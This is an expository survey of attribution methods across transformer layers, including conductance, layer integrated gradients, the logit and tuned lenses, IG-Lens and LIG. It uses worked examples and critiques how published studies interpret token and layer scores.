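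## Token scores at deeper layers compared with scores at the input

An attribution method can rank the tokens of the same text differently at different depths of the model. Integrated gradients at the input scores the words, while conductance and layer IG at a later layer score token positions. Researchers usually display these later scores beside the same words. For conductance, one table relates the two sets of scores.

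### One table with two sets of totals

Choose a point in the residual stream between two layers. Let $T_{ij}$ be the part of the attribution of input token $i$ that passes through position $j$ at this point. It is the per-input conductance that Dhamdhere and colleagues defined, summed over the coordinates $c$ of the token's embedding and the coordinates $k$ of the hidden vector:

$$T_{ij} = \sum_{c,k} (x_{ic} - x'_{ic})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_{jk}}\,\frac{\partial h_{jk}}{\partial x_{ic}}\, d\alpha .$$

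Every path from the input to the output passes through the layer's residual stream at one or more positions, so adding up a token's row gives its integrated-gradients score. Adding up a position's column gives that position's total conductance. The row totals and the column totals each sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.

Suppose BERT classifies the text "not good", and its score for negative sentiment rises by 1 from the baseline to the actual input. An invented table for a middle layer could look like this:

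| Input token | Through the position of "not" | Through the position of "good" | Through the classification position | Integrated gradients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "not" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | **0.7** |
| "good" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.3** |
| Classification token | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Conductance | **0.1** | **0.3** | **0.6** | **1.0** |

At the input, "not" has the highest score. At the middle layer, its position has the lowest score, and most of the attribution is at the classification position. The baseline keeps the classification token, so the token itself contributes nothing and all the attribution at its position came from the two words. Both rankings are correct because integrated gradients shows which words caused the change in the output, while conductance shows where their effect was located at the middle layer.

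A token can also have the same score at both layers for different reasons. "Good" scores 0.3 at the input and at the middle layer. At the input, the score is the contribution of the word itself, most of which passes through the classification position. At the middle layer, two thirds of the score at the position of "good" came from "not".

Choosing a different layer would change the column totals but not the row totals, because integrated gradients doesn't depend on where the network is split. If a word fades from a conductance heat map with depth, its effect has moved to other positions, and the word is no less important to the prediction.

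Different cell values can give the same totals. All the totals would stay the same if "good" instead contributed its whole 0.3 through its own position, and "not" contributed 0.1 through its own position and 0.6 through the classification position. But the position of "good" would then carry nothing from "not".

Layer IG scores add up to the same grand total, but they are not generally the column totals of this table. In the earlier example with $h_1 = x_1^2$, $h_2 = x_2$ and the output $\sqrt{h_1}\,h_2$, each input feeds only one hidden unit, so the off-diagonal cells must be zero and each row total must equal the corresponding column total. But the inputs' scores are one half each, while the layer IG scores are one third and two thirds, so a table with these totals would have to assign attribution to a connection that doesn't exist.

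### Words and positions

After the first attention block, the vector at a word's position already contains information from other words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT. For the hidden vector $\mathbf{h}_j$ at position $j$, they computed its gradient with respect to each input embedding $\mathbf{x}_i$ and divided the size of each gradient by the total:

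$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial \mathbf{h}_j / \partial \mathbf{x}_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial \mathbf{h}_j / \partial \mathbf{x}_k \rVert}.$$

The comparison used 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset, each 26 to 92 tokens long. If all tokens in an example contributed equally, each token's share would be about 1 to 4 percent.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has the largest share |
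|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

A position's own token usually remains the largest single contributor, but the other tokens together contribute more from the first layer on. Most of their contribution comes from close neighbours, although distant tokens gain influence in deeper layers.

Brunner and colleagues also found that the original token remains easy to identify. They trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors to the input embeddings, and the nearest embedding in the same text was the right token in 93 percent of cases. The two results are compatible because picking the right token out of a few dozen requires only a small part of the information in the vector. A vector can therefore be recognisable as "good" even if most of the attribution at its position came from other positions.

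These percentages can't replace the cells of the table because they measure how sensitive a hidden vector is to each word, without regard to the prediction. If the later layers use only the part of the vector that comes from the word at that position, that word can account for most of the position's conductance even if its share of the vector is small. The gradients are also unsigned, and they are computed only at the actual input, so saturation can distort them.

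*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies integrated gradients to the step from one BERT layer to the next. It takes the distance between a position's output vector and its baseline value, and divides that distance among the positions of the previous layer. In the paper's example, a sentence from a financial news story, each word's contributions in the first layer come mostly from the word itself and its neighbours. Around layer 4, the words "The firm's drop in net" receive more from the distant phrase "a decline of 19%", and from layer 9 to layer 11 the contributions become more even.

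This pattern comes from one sentence, and Suzuki and colleagues (2026) did not quantify it. It also doesn't contradict the finding by Brunner and colleagues (2019) that context stays mostly local, because they traced each vector back to the input words, whereas Suzuki and colleagues went back only one layer, to vectors that are already mixtures.

The scores also depend on the baseline. The example uses zero vectors, but Suzuki and colleagues also tested a baseline that sets every position to the vector of the token being examined. That token's own contribution is then always zero because its vector equals the baseline, so this baseline can't be used to measure how much of a word remains at its position.

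An ordinary decoder uses the same vector at each position to store context and to predict the next token. A high score at a word's position in a deeper layer may therefore reflect the word itself, the previous word or the model's prediction of the next word. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, analysed a design that uses separate states for storing context and for predicting. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on hidden vectors, could detect the previous token in the storage state through its final layer, but in the prediction state this information disappeared in the later layers.

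Mixing also affects comparisons between text and images. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applies layer IG to the first language block of vision-language models and reports how much of the attribution falls on each kind of token. If the image comes before the text, attention in that block can copy image information to text positions. The text share measured at the block's output, Captum's default, would then include attribution to this image information.

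The study also takes absolute values before computing the shares. Suppose two image tokens score 0.6 and −0.6 and the only text token scores 0.2. The image gets 86 percent of the absolute total, although its net contribution is zero.

### The last layer

At the output of the last layer, the mathematics alone determines which position gets the score. Suppose the target output depends only on the final vector at position $p$, so that $G(h) = g(\mathbf{h}_p)$. Then for every other position $j$,

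$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_{jk}} = 0$$

at every possible hidden state. This derivative is a factor inside the integrals for both conductance and layer IG, so both methods give position $j$ a score of zero. By completeness, position $p$ receives the whole change in the output, $F(x) - F(x')$.

The proof makes no assumption about the text or the weights, so a network with random weights would show the same concentration on a string of random words. A final normalisation, as in Llama models, makes no difference because it treats each position separately. For the "not good" example, the column totals would be 0, 0 and 1, while the row totals would still be 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

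The result doesn't extend to the layer before, where every position can still affect the output through the last attention block. If scores at that layer concentrate on one position, that is a property of the model. The result also doesn't apply exactly to targets that depend on several final vectors, such as a probability that compares all the words in a passage.

### Methods used in layer-by-layer studies

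Captum's BERT tutorials contain widely copied heat maps of token scores by layer for question answering. *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* (Ramnath, Nema and colleagues, 2020) is a larger study of the same kind of task. Rahimi and colleagues (2026) scored positions in decoders. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, studied DiffuGPT-M, which starts from masked tokens and fills them in over many steps.

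| Study | Method | Target output | Treatment of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Conductance | Highest start or end logit | Signed sum for each position, then each layer's list divided by its Euclidean norm |
| Ramnath and colleagues | Layer IG, with a zero baseline at every layer | Probability of the answer | Norm for each passage word, divided so that the words add up to 1 |
| Rahimi and colleagues | Conductance | Next-token logit | Signed sum for each position, divided so that the positions add up to 1 |
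| Aswal and Hudelot | Layer IG | A score based on the log-probability of a chosen output | Signed sum for each position, with absolute values for some summaries |

### Heat maps for BERT question answering

In Captum's example, the answer to "What is important to us?" starts at "to" and ends at "kinds". For the start of the answer, Captum reports that the score of "what" rises from layer 1 to layer 9 and then declines, while "to" becomes prominent in the last two layers. For the end of the answer, "kinds" has a positive score in every layer and stands out most in the last two.

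It follows from the proof above that "to" and "kinds" are prominent in the last layer. BERT computes the end logit of "kinds" from the final vector at that position, so no other position could contribute to it. The two tokens are also prominent one layer earlier, which the proof does not guarantee, so that result is a finding about the model.

Other details of the heat maps are harder to reconcile with the proof. Captum describes "what" as scoring highly for the end of the answer in the last 11 layers, and "em", the first part of "empower", as scoring highly for the start in the last three. Both ranges include the final layer, layer 12, where both tokens should score zero if the target were the logit of the chosen answer token.

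The likely cause is the shifting target mentioned earlier, which is the highest logit at each point on the path. For example, "what" might have the highest end logit at the baseline, 1, and rise to 2 before "kinds" overtakes it and climbs to 6. In the last layer, "what" would then get a score of 1 and "kinds" would get 4. Part of the score of "what" would therefore come from the change of target, not from its role in selecting "kinds". Fixing the target to the chosen token's logit would remove this effect.

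The scaling also makes it hard to compare layers. Suppose three positions have raw scores of 1, 1 and 1 in one layer and 1, 2 and 0 in the next. Dividing by the norm lowers the first position's score from 0.58 to 0.45, although its conductance hasn't changed. A gradual rise or fall in a position's score on the heat map can therefore result from changes at other positions.

Captum's second tutorial recomputes the heat maps by varying only the word embeddings. The answer tokens remain prominent in the last two layers, as the mathematics guarantees, but the scores in the middle layers change. In the heat map for the start of the answer, "important" now scores highly in layers 5 and 6, and the score for "what" keeps rising until layer 10.

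Captum also plots the distribution of the 768 coordinate scores at the position of "kinds", without the scaling. For the start of the answer, the spread shrinks with depth. It finally vanishes because the start logit of "to" doesn't depend on the final vector at "kinds". For the end of the answer, the spread stays about the same.

Another plot shows the entropy of these distributions, which measures how evenly the coordinate scores fill their range. The entropy barely changes from layer to layer. But the code divides each layer's own range into 100 bins, so multiplying all the scores in a layer by ten would not change its entropy. The plot describes the shape of the distribution at one position and doesn't measure how widely the attribution spreads across words.

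*CLIFT* (2023), a study of question answering on clinical texts, repeats Captum's analysis and reports similar patterns. "Heart failure" scores highly in the later layers, and the spread of scores for the start of the answer again shrinks to zero. The second result does not independently confirm Captum's, because it would appear in any model of this design whenever the plotted position is not the one that determines the logit.

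### Ramnath and colleagues on reading comprehension

Ramnath and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD and on DuoRC, which has longer passages. For each question, they took the five passage words with the highest scores at each layer and counted how many were part of the answer, how many also appeared in the question, and how many were within five words of the answer. They then averaged these counts over many questions.

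| Layer | SQuAD: answer | SQuAD: question | SQuAD: near the answer | DuoRC: answer | DuoRC: question | DuoRC: near the answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 27.0% | 22.9% | 9.5% | 35.1% | 17.9% | 27.5% |
| 10 | 34.3% | 10.6% | 13.4% | 43.9% | 5.6% | 15.9% |
| 11 | 34.6% | 12.0% | 13.7% | 44.4% | 6.0% | 33.7% |

They conclude that early layers connect the passage with the question, while later layers focus on the answer and the words around it. The changes are modest. On SQuAD, the answer's share rises from about 1.3 of the five words to 1.7. The claim about surrounding words doesn't hold consistently. On DuoRC, their share falls to 15.9 percent before jumping in the last layer.

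The general shift from question words to answer words is expected mathematically, because the final layer computes the answer's start and end logits from the vectors at those two positions, so attribution has to move there at some depth. But the proof doesn't show how early the shift begins or why it reverses at some layers. On SQuAD, for instance, the share of question words rises from 12.3 percent in layer 7 to 18.9 percent in layer 8.

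Their target is a probability, so positions outside the answer can still receive scores at the last layer. If $p_s$ is the probability that the answer starts at $s$ and $z_j$ is the start logit of another word $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial p_s}{\partial z_j} = -\,p_s\,p_j .$$

Words that are plausible alternatives under the model have a large $p_j$, so they strongly reduce the answer's probability. Ramnath and colleagues score each word by a norm, so evidence against the answer also gets a positive score.

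For questions that begin with "how many" or "how much", the share of a passage's numbers that ranked in the top five by score rose from 5.6 percent in layer 0 to 15.5 percent in layer 11 on SQuAD, and from 12.9 to 22.6 percent on DuoRC. The researchers found this puzzling because BERT still answered 87 percent of such SQuAD questions exactly right. The other numbers in a passage are the most plausible wrong answers to these questions, and they may have high unsigned scores because the model is rejecting them. Signed scores would show whether this is the reason.

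With a zero baseline at every layer, each layer's scores add up to a different total. Normalising each layer's scores to sum to 1 hides this difference.

### Decoders and the shift towards recent tokens

Rahimi and colleagues studied ten-word windows and found that the last two positions' share of conductance grew with depth in all four decoders. In the final layer, the last word received all of the conductance. Rahimi and colleagues recognise that the final-layer result is expected, but part of the increase before it also follows from the mathematics.

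Because of a decoder's mask, any attribution passing through the first $m$ positions at one layer must have passed through the first $m$ positions at the layer before. If no flow between positions is negative, the share of the first $m$ positions cannot increase with depth, so attribution can only shift toward later positions.

In a decoder, the scores of recent positions will therefore usually rise steadily with depth, because those positions carry more of what earlier words contributed. The rise doesn't show that deeper layers rely more on the recent words themselves. Its starting point and rate depend on the model. In early layers, the first two positions received more than 25 percent of the conductance in Llama 3 and GPT-Neo, and less in Phi-2. An even spread would have given them 20 percent.

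GPT-Neo's share for the first positions also rose and fell in the early layers. Non-negative flows alone can't produce such a rise, so it must involve either negative contributions or numerical error. Rahimi and colleagues suggest it comes from the model's alternation between local and global attention. Numerical error is hard to rule out because they divide the scores by their own sum, which makes them always add up to 1.

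Function words, such as determiners and prepositions, had a larger share of their conductance in the most recent positions than content words did, and content words had a larger share in the earliest positions. Both differences appeared in all four models over much of their depth and vanished at the final layer. Their disappearance there follows from the mathematics, but the differences at earlier layers do not.

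Rahimi and colleagues suggest that function words matter most to the model when they are near the point of prediction, but the scores support this claim only for the words' positions, not for the words themselves. If "the" comes just before the prediction, the hidden state at its position also contains information that attention has copied from earlier nouns and verbs.

Scores at the input can show the opposite bias, as in *Jacobian Scopes*, where integrated gradients favoured the earliest tokens. Early words can have high row totals while the last position has the highest column total, because the effect of the early words has to reach that position before it can change the prediction. A difference between input scores and a late-layer heat map therefore need not mean that the model shifts from using the beginning of the text to using the end.

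### Prompt scores in a diffusion language model

Aswal and Hudelot used layer IG to measure how a prompt affects the text that DiffuGPT-M generates, at different layers and generation steps. Their baseline masks the prompt but keeps the generated tokens. In one example, the model has to decide whether "channel" has the same meaning in two sentences. The scores on the prompt are largest in the shallow layers and shrink with depth.

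Both ends of this decline follow from the mathematics. At the embeddings, the generated tokens are the same in both runs, so the prompt positions must hold the entire score. At the last layer, only the positions that produce the output can have a score. These can include the last prompt token, because the model predicts each token from the position before it. The completeness total covers all positions, so the score that leaves the prompt reappears at the generated positions. The score still at the prompt is the part of its effect that later layers have yet to transfer.

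The example also shows the risk of treating positions as words. "France" has a negative score in the shallowest layers and a positive one by the middle of the network. Aswal and Hudelot describe this as early evidence against a shared meaning that deeper layers override. But by the middle layers, the position of "France" may also hold information from "channel" and "England", so the score may change sign because of that added information rather than because the model uses the word differently.

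They used the same scores to investigate why the model answers "Yes" too often. The model was right in 90.8 percent of cases where the two meanings matched, but in only 36.4 percent where they differed. In the 24-layer network, the average depth of the prompt scores, weighted by absolute size, was 7.017 for "Yes" answers and 7.014 for "No" answers, so they conclude that a difference in depth doesn't explain the bias.

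The comparison is fair because the same constraints apply to both kinds of answer. But an average near 7 doesn't mean that the model uses the evidence at layer 7, because the scores must shrink towards the last layer, which shifts the average towards the input.

A result from a reasoning task is more informative because it compares prompt tokens with one another. The model received a list of facts, some irrelevant, and had to follow a chain of them to an answer. Aswal and Hudelot scored each token by how much it favoured the right option over the wrong one. For correct answers, the relevant facts' share of the positive scores was 15 percentage points higher than their share of the fact tokens, and the scores became more concentrated on them in later layers. Randomly chosen chains of the same length averaged 2 points below chance. The last-layer proof gives no reason to expect relevant facts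 to score higher than irrelevant ones.

For wrong answers, the corresponding figure was 13.8 points. Aswal and Hudelot infer that the model found the right facts but failed in using them. However, the scores are assigned to token positions, and attention in this model runs in both directions, so information about the irrelevant facts may instead have already moved to the positions of the relevant ones.

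### Assigning deep scores to words

In *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, Hou and Castanon (2023) also address the problem that scores correspond to input words only at the embedding layer. They want to base explanations on later layers because they expect these to contain more information about the task and less about general language structure. Their solution uses the part of a pretrained model that predicts masked words.

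They apply this prediction head to the hidden vector at each position and obtain a probability for every word in the vocabulary. If the head assigns word $i$ a probability $P_{ji}$ at position $j$, and the position has a score $s_j$, the word receives

$$\sum_j P_{ji}\, s_j .$$

The method keeps only words that occur in the input and sets negative totals to zero. It can also keep only the highest-ranked words at each position. In the main version, $s_j$ is gradient times activation, summed over the coordinates, but the method also works with other layer scores.

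Hou and Castanon report that removing the words chosen in this way lowers a classifier's performance more than removing those chosen by competing methods. This supports using the method to find useful words, but the probabilities measure which word a vector resembles rather than which words produced its score. In the invented table, the head would probably classify the vector at "good" as "good" and assign most of the 0.3 to that word, although 0.2 came from "not". The method also can't separate two occurrences of the same word, because they share one entry in the vocabulary.

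The cells $T_{ij}$ give the exact division for conductance. A researcher can compute them with the patch method of Lundstrom and colleagues, using a single token as the patch. A text of 100 tokens and a path of 50 points would need 5,000 small steps, but each step provides the cells for every layer.

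## Dividing a prediction among the layers

The residual stream between any two layers of a transformer is a full cut through the network, so its conductance scores add up to the whole change in the output, $F(x) - F(x')$, whether the cut comes after layer 3 or layer 30. Dhamdhere and colleagues treat this equality as a strength, because it means that no evidence is lost on the way through the network. But because every layer has the same total, conductance can't show which layer mattered most. Adding the scores from all layers of a 32-layer model gives 32 times the change in the output, because this counts the same effect once per layer.

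Rahimi and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing positions within each layer. Ranking whole layers by the size of their scores runs into it, because scores that cancel in the total still raise the mean absolute score. For example, two units that score 3 and −2 have the same total as two that score 0.5 each, but their mean absolute score is 2.5 instead of 0.5. The mean also falls when the same total is spread over more units.

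*Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* uses such means to weight the blocks of image encoders, in order to choose the best vision-language model for a new task. One step is to compare tasks within each model, which is safer than ranking layers because the layer sizes are the same for every task. The computed distances between tasks correlated only weakly with differences in accuracy, at 0.01 to 0.13 in five models. A rival measure based on text descriptions did worse, at −0.13 to 0.03.

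### Routes that pass through several blocks

Scoring each block's output instead of the stream produces different totals, because the stream bypasses every block, but these totals still overlap. For example, a stream might have a single coordinate and two blocks, each of which adds a copy of its input to the stream. An initial value of 1 becomes 2 after block 1 and 4 after block 2, giving an output of 4. With a baseline of 0, the output rises by 4.

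Four routes lead from the input to the output, and each carries 1. One bypasses both blocks, one goes through block 1 only, one through block 2 only, and one through both.

| Quantity | Embedding | Block 1 | Block 2 | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conductance of the stream at that point | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Conductance of the component's own output | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Fall in the output when the component is set to zero | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
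| What the component writes straight to the final stream | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A block's conductance includes every route through that block, so the route through both blocks counts twice. The block scores also leave out the route that bypasses both blocks, and these two errors happen to cancel, giving the correct total of 4. With 32 such blocks, an average route passes through 16 of them, so the block scores add up to 16 times the change in the output.

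A method has to assign each route to a single component for the shares to add up to the total. The method in the last row of the table assigns each route to its last component. Researchers call this direct logit attribution when the output is a logit. The final stream is the sum of the embedding and all block outputs, so each of these contributes separately to the logit once the divisor in the final normalisation is fixed. The softmax prevents such simple addition for probabilities.

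### The logit lens

A model normally applies its final normalisation and output matrix only to the last hidden state. The logit lens applies them to an earlier one, as if the model stopped there. For a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at one position and a target token $y$, the reading is

$$f(\mathbf{h}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{h})\big)_y ,$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using a 48-layer version of GPT-2. The first layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave plausible guesses, and these usually came close to the final prediction well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with "oregressive".

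In another text, the phrase "when people say plasma" occurred twice. The model could have copied the second "plasma" from the first, but the lens showed the word only in the very last layers. As nostalgebraist notes, the model must have kept some representation of the word that the lens didn't show.

The logit lens relies on all layers using roughly the same coordinates as the final layer. Residual connections encourage this but don't guarantee it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The paper's tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer, gave sensible predictions at earlier layers.

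The choice of lens affects the layer at which a prediction seems to appear. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model completes a phrase by going from "best" to "worst". The relevant components appeared only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but were legible from layer 3 with the tuned lens.

### IG-Lens

*IG-Lens* (June 2026) divides the probability of a predicted token among the layers of a decoder. The method has five steps:

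1. Run the model once on the text and record the hidden states $\mathbf{h}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_k$ at the predicting position after $k$ chosen layers, including the last.
2. Choose a baseline vector $\mathbf{h}_0$. The paper uses an average of hidden vectors over the sequence.
3. Use the logit-lens reading $f$ as the output to explain.
4. Draw a path that goes in a straight line from $\mathbf{h}_0$ to $\mathbf{h}_1$, from there to $\mathbf{h}_2$, and so on to $\mathbf{h}_k$.
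5. Integrate the gradient of $f$ along each segment, and give the result to the layer where the segment ends.

The gradient theorem, the version of the fundamental theorem of calculus for paths, then gives layer $j$ the share

$$s_j = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(\mathbf{h}_{j-1} + \alpha(\mathbf{h}_j - \mathbf{h}_{j-1})\big)\cdot(\mathbf{h}_j - \mathbf{h}_{j-1})\, d\alpha = f(\mathbf{h}_j) - f(\mathbf{h}_{j-1}).$$

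In the sum of all shares, every intermediate reading cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves $f(\mathbf{h}_k) - f(\mathbf{h}_0)$, the final probability minus the reading at the baseline.

Each share after the first is therefore the difference between two logit-lens readings, and the first is a reading minus the baseline's. Subtracting the readings directly would give the same numbers, as would integrating along any other path between the same hidden states. The paper's default calculation uses no gradients. It divides each segment into small steps and adds up the changes in $f$. The paper calls the underlying identity elementary and presents the exact division of a probability as its contribution.

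Integration would be useful for dividing a layer's share further. If a layer adds an attention output $\mathbf{a}$ and a feed-forward output $\mathbf{m}$ to the stream, multiplying each output by the average gradient along the segment splits the share between them. The default calculation can't do this because it doesn't compute that gradient.

An exact total also doesn't show that the individual shares are meaningful, because the successive differences in any list of numbers add up to the last number minus the first. Differences between tuned-lens readings would also add up exactly, but they could place the main increase at another layer. *IG-Lens* criticises the logit lens as biased, but its own shares have the same bias.

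#### The example with Hanoi

The paper applies the method to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers. The question is "What is the capital of Vietnam?" and the answer is "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The table shows the shares for six of the answer's tokens. The paper leaves out the values for layer 16, but they can be calculated from the totals.

| Predicted token | Up to layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Total |
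|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "The" | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.710 | 0.213 | 0.936 |
| "capital" | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| "Vietnam" | 0.504 | 0.041 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.119 | 1.000 |
| "is" | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
| "H" | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.277 | 0.984 |
| "anoi" | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 | 1.000 |

The word "capital", which appears in the question, is already readable at layer 12. The two pieces of "Hanoi" become readable mainly in the last two layers. The negative share for "capital" means that layer 14 made the word less readable before layer 15 restored its readability.

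The shares depend on the layers the user selects. Here the path goes directly from the baseline to layer 12, so layer 12's share also covers everything before it. "Capital" may have become readable much earlier than layer 12.

*IG-Lens* also defines an onset, the layer by which the accumulated shares reach a fixed fraction of the total. The reported onsets are layer 12 for "capital" and "Vietnam", 15 for "H" and 16 for "anoi". The current code adds up absolute values, so a layer that lowers the probability also counts as progress towards the onset. The plan for the paper's evaluation is to use signed shares instead.

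#### Why layer conductance does not telescope

The paper's explanation of how conductance differs from IG-Lens is wrong. It says that layer conductance scores don't add up across layers because each layer has "its own baseline", but conductance uses the same baseline for every layer, an input to the whole model. In Captum, the user supplies this baseline.

The real reason is that each full cut already accounts for the entire change, so subtracting one layer's total from the next gives every layer a share of zero. The paper's explanation would fit the version of layer IG that Ramnath and colleagues used for reading comprehension. That version uses a separate zero vector as the baseline at every layer, so the totals can differ from layer to layer.

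#### Effects routed through later blocks

IG-Lens measures when a prediction becomes readable, and the paper acknowledges that the method leaves out whatever a hidden state contributes through later attention and feed-forward blocks. In the example with two doubling blocks, the readings are 1, 2 and 4, so block 1 gets a share of 1 and block 2 gets 2. Setting either block to zero lowers the output by 2, but block 1 gets a smaller share because the method gives block 2 all the credit for the route through both blocks.

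It also tracks only the position where the model makes its prediction. Suppose that layer 5 retrieves "Hanoi" at the position of "Vietnam" in the question, and an attention head in layer 15 copies it to the end of the text. The method would credit layer 15 with this contribution and give layer 5 no share of it.

A lens can account for later layers by estimating their average effect. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) does this with the Jacobian lens. The lens computes the derivative of the final hidden states with respect to an earlier hidden state and averages it over positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying a hidden state by this average matrix before applying the output layer reveals words the model is inclined to produce, now or later. The readings are still mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model. The LessWrong post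 *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the method on a smaller model. Because the matrix is an average over many texts, it can't show what a layer contributed to a particular prediction.

### LIG and the mixing of tokens within a layer

Suzuki and colleagues' Layer-wise Integrated Gradients (LIG) is a different method from Captum's LayerIntegratedGradients, despite the similar name. LIG takes the distance between a token's vector after a BERT layer and its baseline value, and divides that distance among the tokens at the start of the layer. It does not use the model's prediction.

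The distance provides the single number that integrated gradients needs. If $\mathbf{u}_j(\alpha)$ is the output at token $j$ when all input vectors have covered a fraction $\alpha$ of their paths, the target is

$$D_j(\alpha) = \lVert \mathbf{u}_j(\alpha) - \mathbf{u}_j(0)\rVert .$$

The contributions of the input tokens add up to the full distance by completeness, so dividing each one by that distance gives shares that add up to 1. For example, suppose an output starts at zero and is the sum of $(3, 0)$ from token A and $(0, 4)$ from token B. It moves a distance of 5, of which token A contributes 1.8 and token B 3.2, so their shares are 0.36 and 0.64.

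#### Multiplying the two steps

LIG divides a layer into an attention step, which produces one output vector per head, and a feed-forward step, which turns those head outputs into the token's next vector. Let $a_{ijh}$ be the share of input token $i$ in the output of head $h$ at token $j$, and let $m_{hj}$ be the share of that head in the new vector at $j$. The combined share of token $i$ is

$$c_{ij} = \sum_h a_{ijh}\, m_{hj}.$$

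Suzuki and colleagues compare these products with shares computed directly for the whole layer. The two can differ because LIG reduces each step to one number before multiplying. Suppose the output in the example with tokens A and B is the only head output, and the feed-forward step uses only its first coordinate. Token A is responsible for the whole result, but the product still gives it a share of 0.36. Conductance avoids this error by multiplying the derivatives coordinate by coordinate before summing them.

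#### Agreement with the whole layer

The researchers tested BERT-base on 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank, using 32 integration steps. For each token in each layer, they computed the Euclidean distance between the list of products and the list of whole-layer shares. For scale, moving 15 percent of the total from one token to another gives a distance of about 0.21, and moving 54 percent gives about 0.77.

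The calculation needs a baseline for the whole layer and one for each of the two steps. The options are

- **zero**, a vector of zeros,
- **own token**, where every input token starts as a copy of token $j$, so that $j$'s own contribution is always zero,
- **own token, completed**, which adds an estimate of the missing contribution based on its proportion under the zero baseline, and
- **inherited**, which starts the feed-forward step from the head outputs at the beginning of the own-token path.

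The table lists the three best combinations for each whole-layer baseline.

| Whole layer | Attention step | Feed-forward step | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Zero | Own token, completed | Zero | 0.769 |
| Zero | Own token, completed | Inherited | 0.770 |
| Zero | Zero | Zero | 0.777 |
| Own token | Own token | Zero | 0.214 |
| Own token | Own token | Inherited | 0.214 |
| Own token | Own token, completed | Zero | 0.239 |
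| Own token, completed | Own token, completed | Zero | 0.784 |
| Own token, completed | Own token, completed | Inherited | 0.784 |
| Own token, completed | Zero | Zero | 0.791 |

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the attention baseline matters most. Changing it shifts the distance by 0.007 to 0.025 among the combinations listed, while switching the feed-forward baseline between zero and inherited shifts the distance by at most about 0.001. They warn against comparing distances across different whole-layer baselines, because each baseline changes the shares that the products have to match.

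The skip connection probably explains much of the gap between 0.21 and 0.77. In the feed-forward step, LIG keeps the skip connection at its actual value, so the products leave out what a token passes directly to its own next vector. A whole-layer calculation that starts at zero includes this contribution. With the own-token baseline, token $j$ doesn't change, so its skip connection contributes nothing to either calculation. The better agreement therefore comes partly from leaving out the skip connection, one of the main routes through the layer.

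Agreement also can't show that the shares are correct, since both calculations use integrated gradients on the same kind of distance. LIG can't rank layers by importance either, because the shares for each token add up to 1 in every layer, and a large movement of a hidden vector may have no effect on the prediction.

### What a layer causes

To find out what a layer causes, a researcher has to change it and let the later layers respond. *IG-Lens* proposes ablating the onset layer, which should lower the token's probability more than ablating another layer if the onset is meaningful. The paper reports no results for this test, so it is still unknown whether the onset predicts which layer matters.

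An earlier experiment in *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives reason for doubt. They studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual sentences. They measured the direct effect of each attention and feed-forward block by applying the model's output layer to the block's output, and the total effect by replacing the block's output with its value from another sentence and running the rest of the model. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers.

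The direct effect was also often larger than the total effect. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the probability of the top token, also lowered it less. A layer can therefore make a large direct contribution even if later layers would compensate for its loss. The experiment measured logits, whereas IG-Lens divides probabilities, but both depend on what the output layer can decode directly.

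The replacement value affects the result too. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites several studies in which the choice of ablation changed which components seemed important. A ranking of layers by ablation therefore depends on a reference, much as an attribution score does.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared readability with the effects of skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers but affected the current prediction just as much. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier positions had almost no effect on later predictions, except for a few layers at the very top.

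The logit lens started to approach the final prediction at about the same depth, near the middle of the model. Dividing credit according to the lens would therefore assign most of it to the second half, even though later layers and later tokens depend on what the first half computes.

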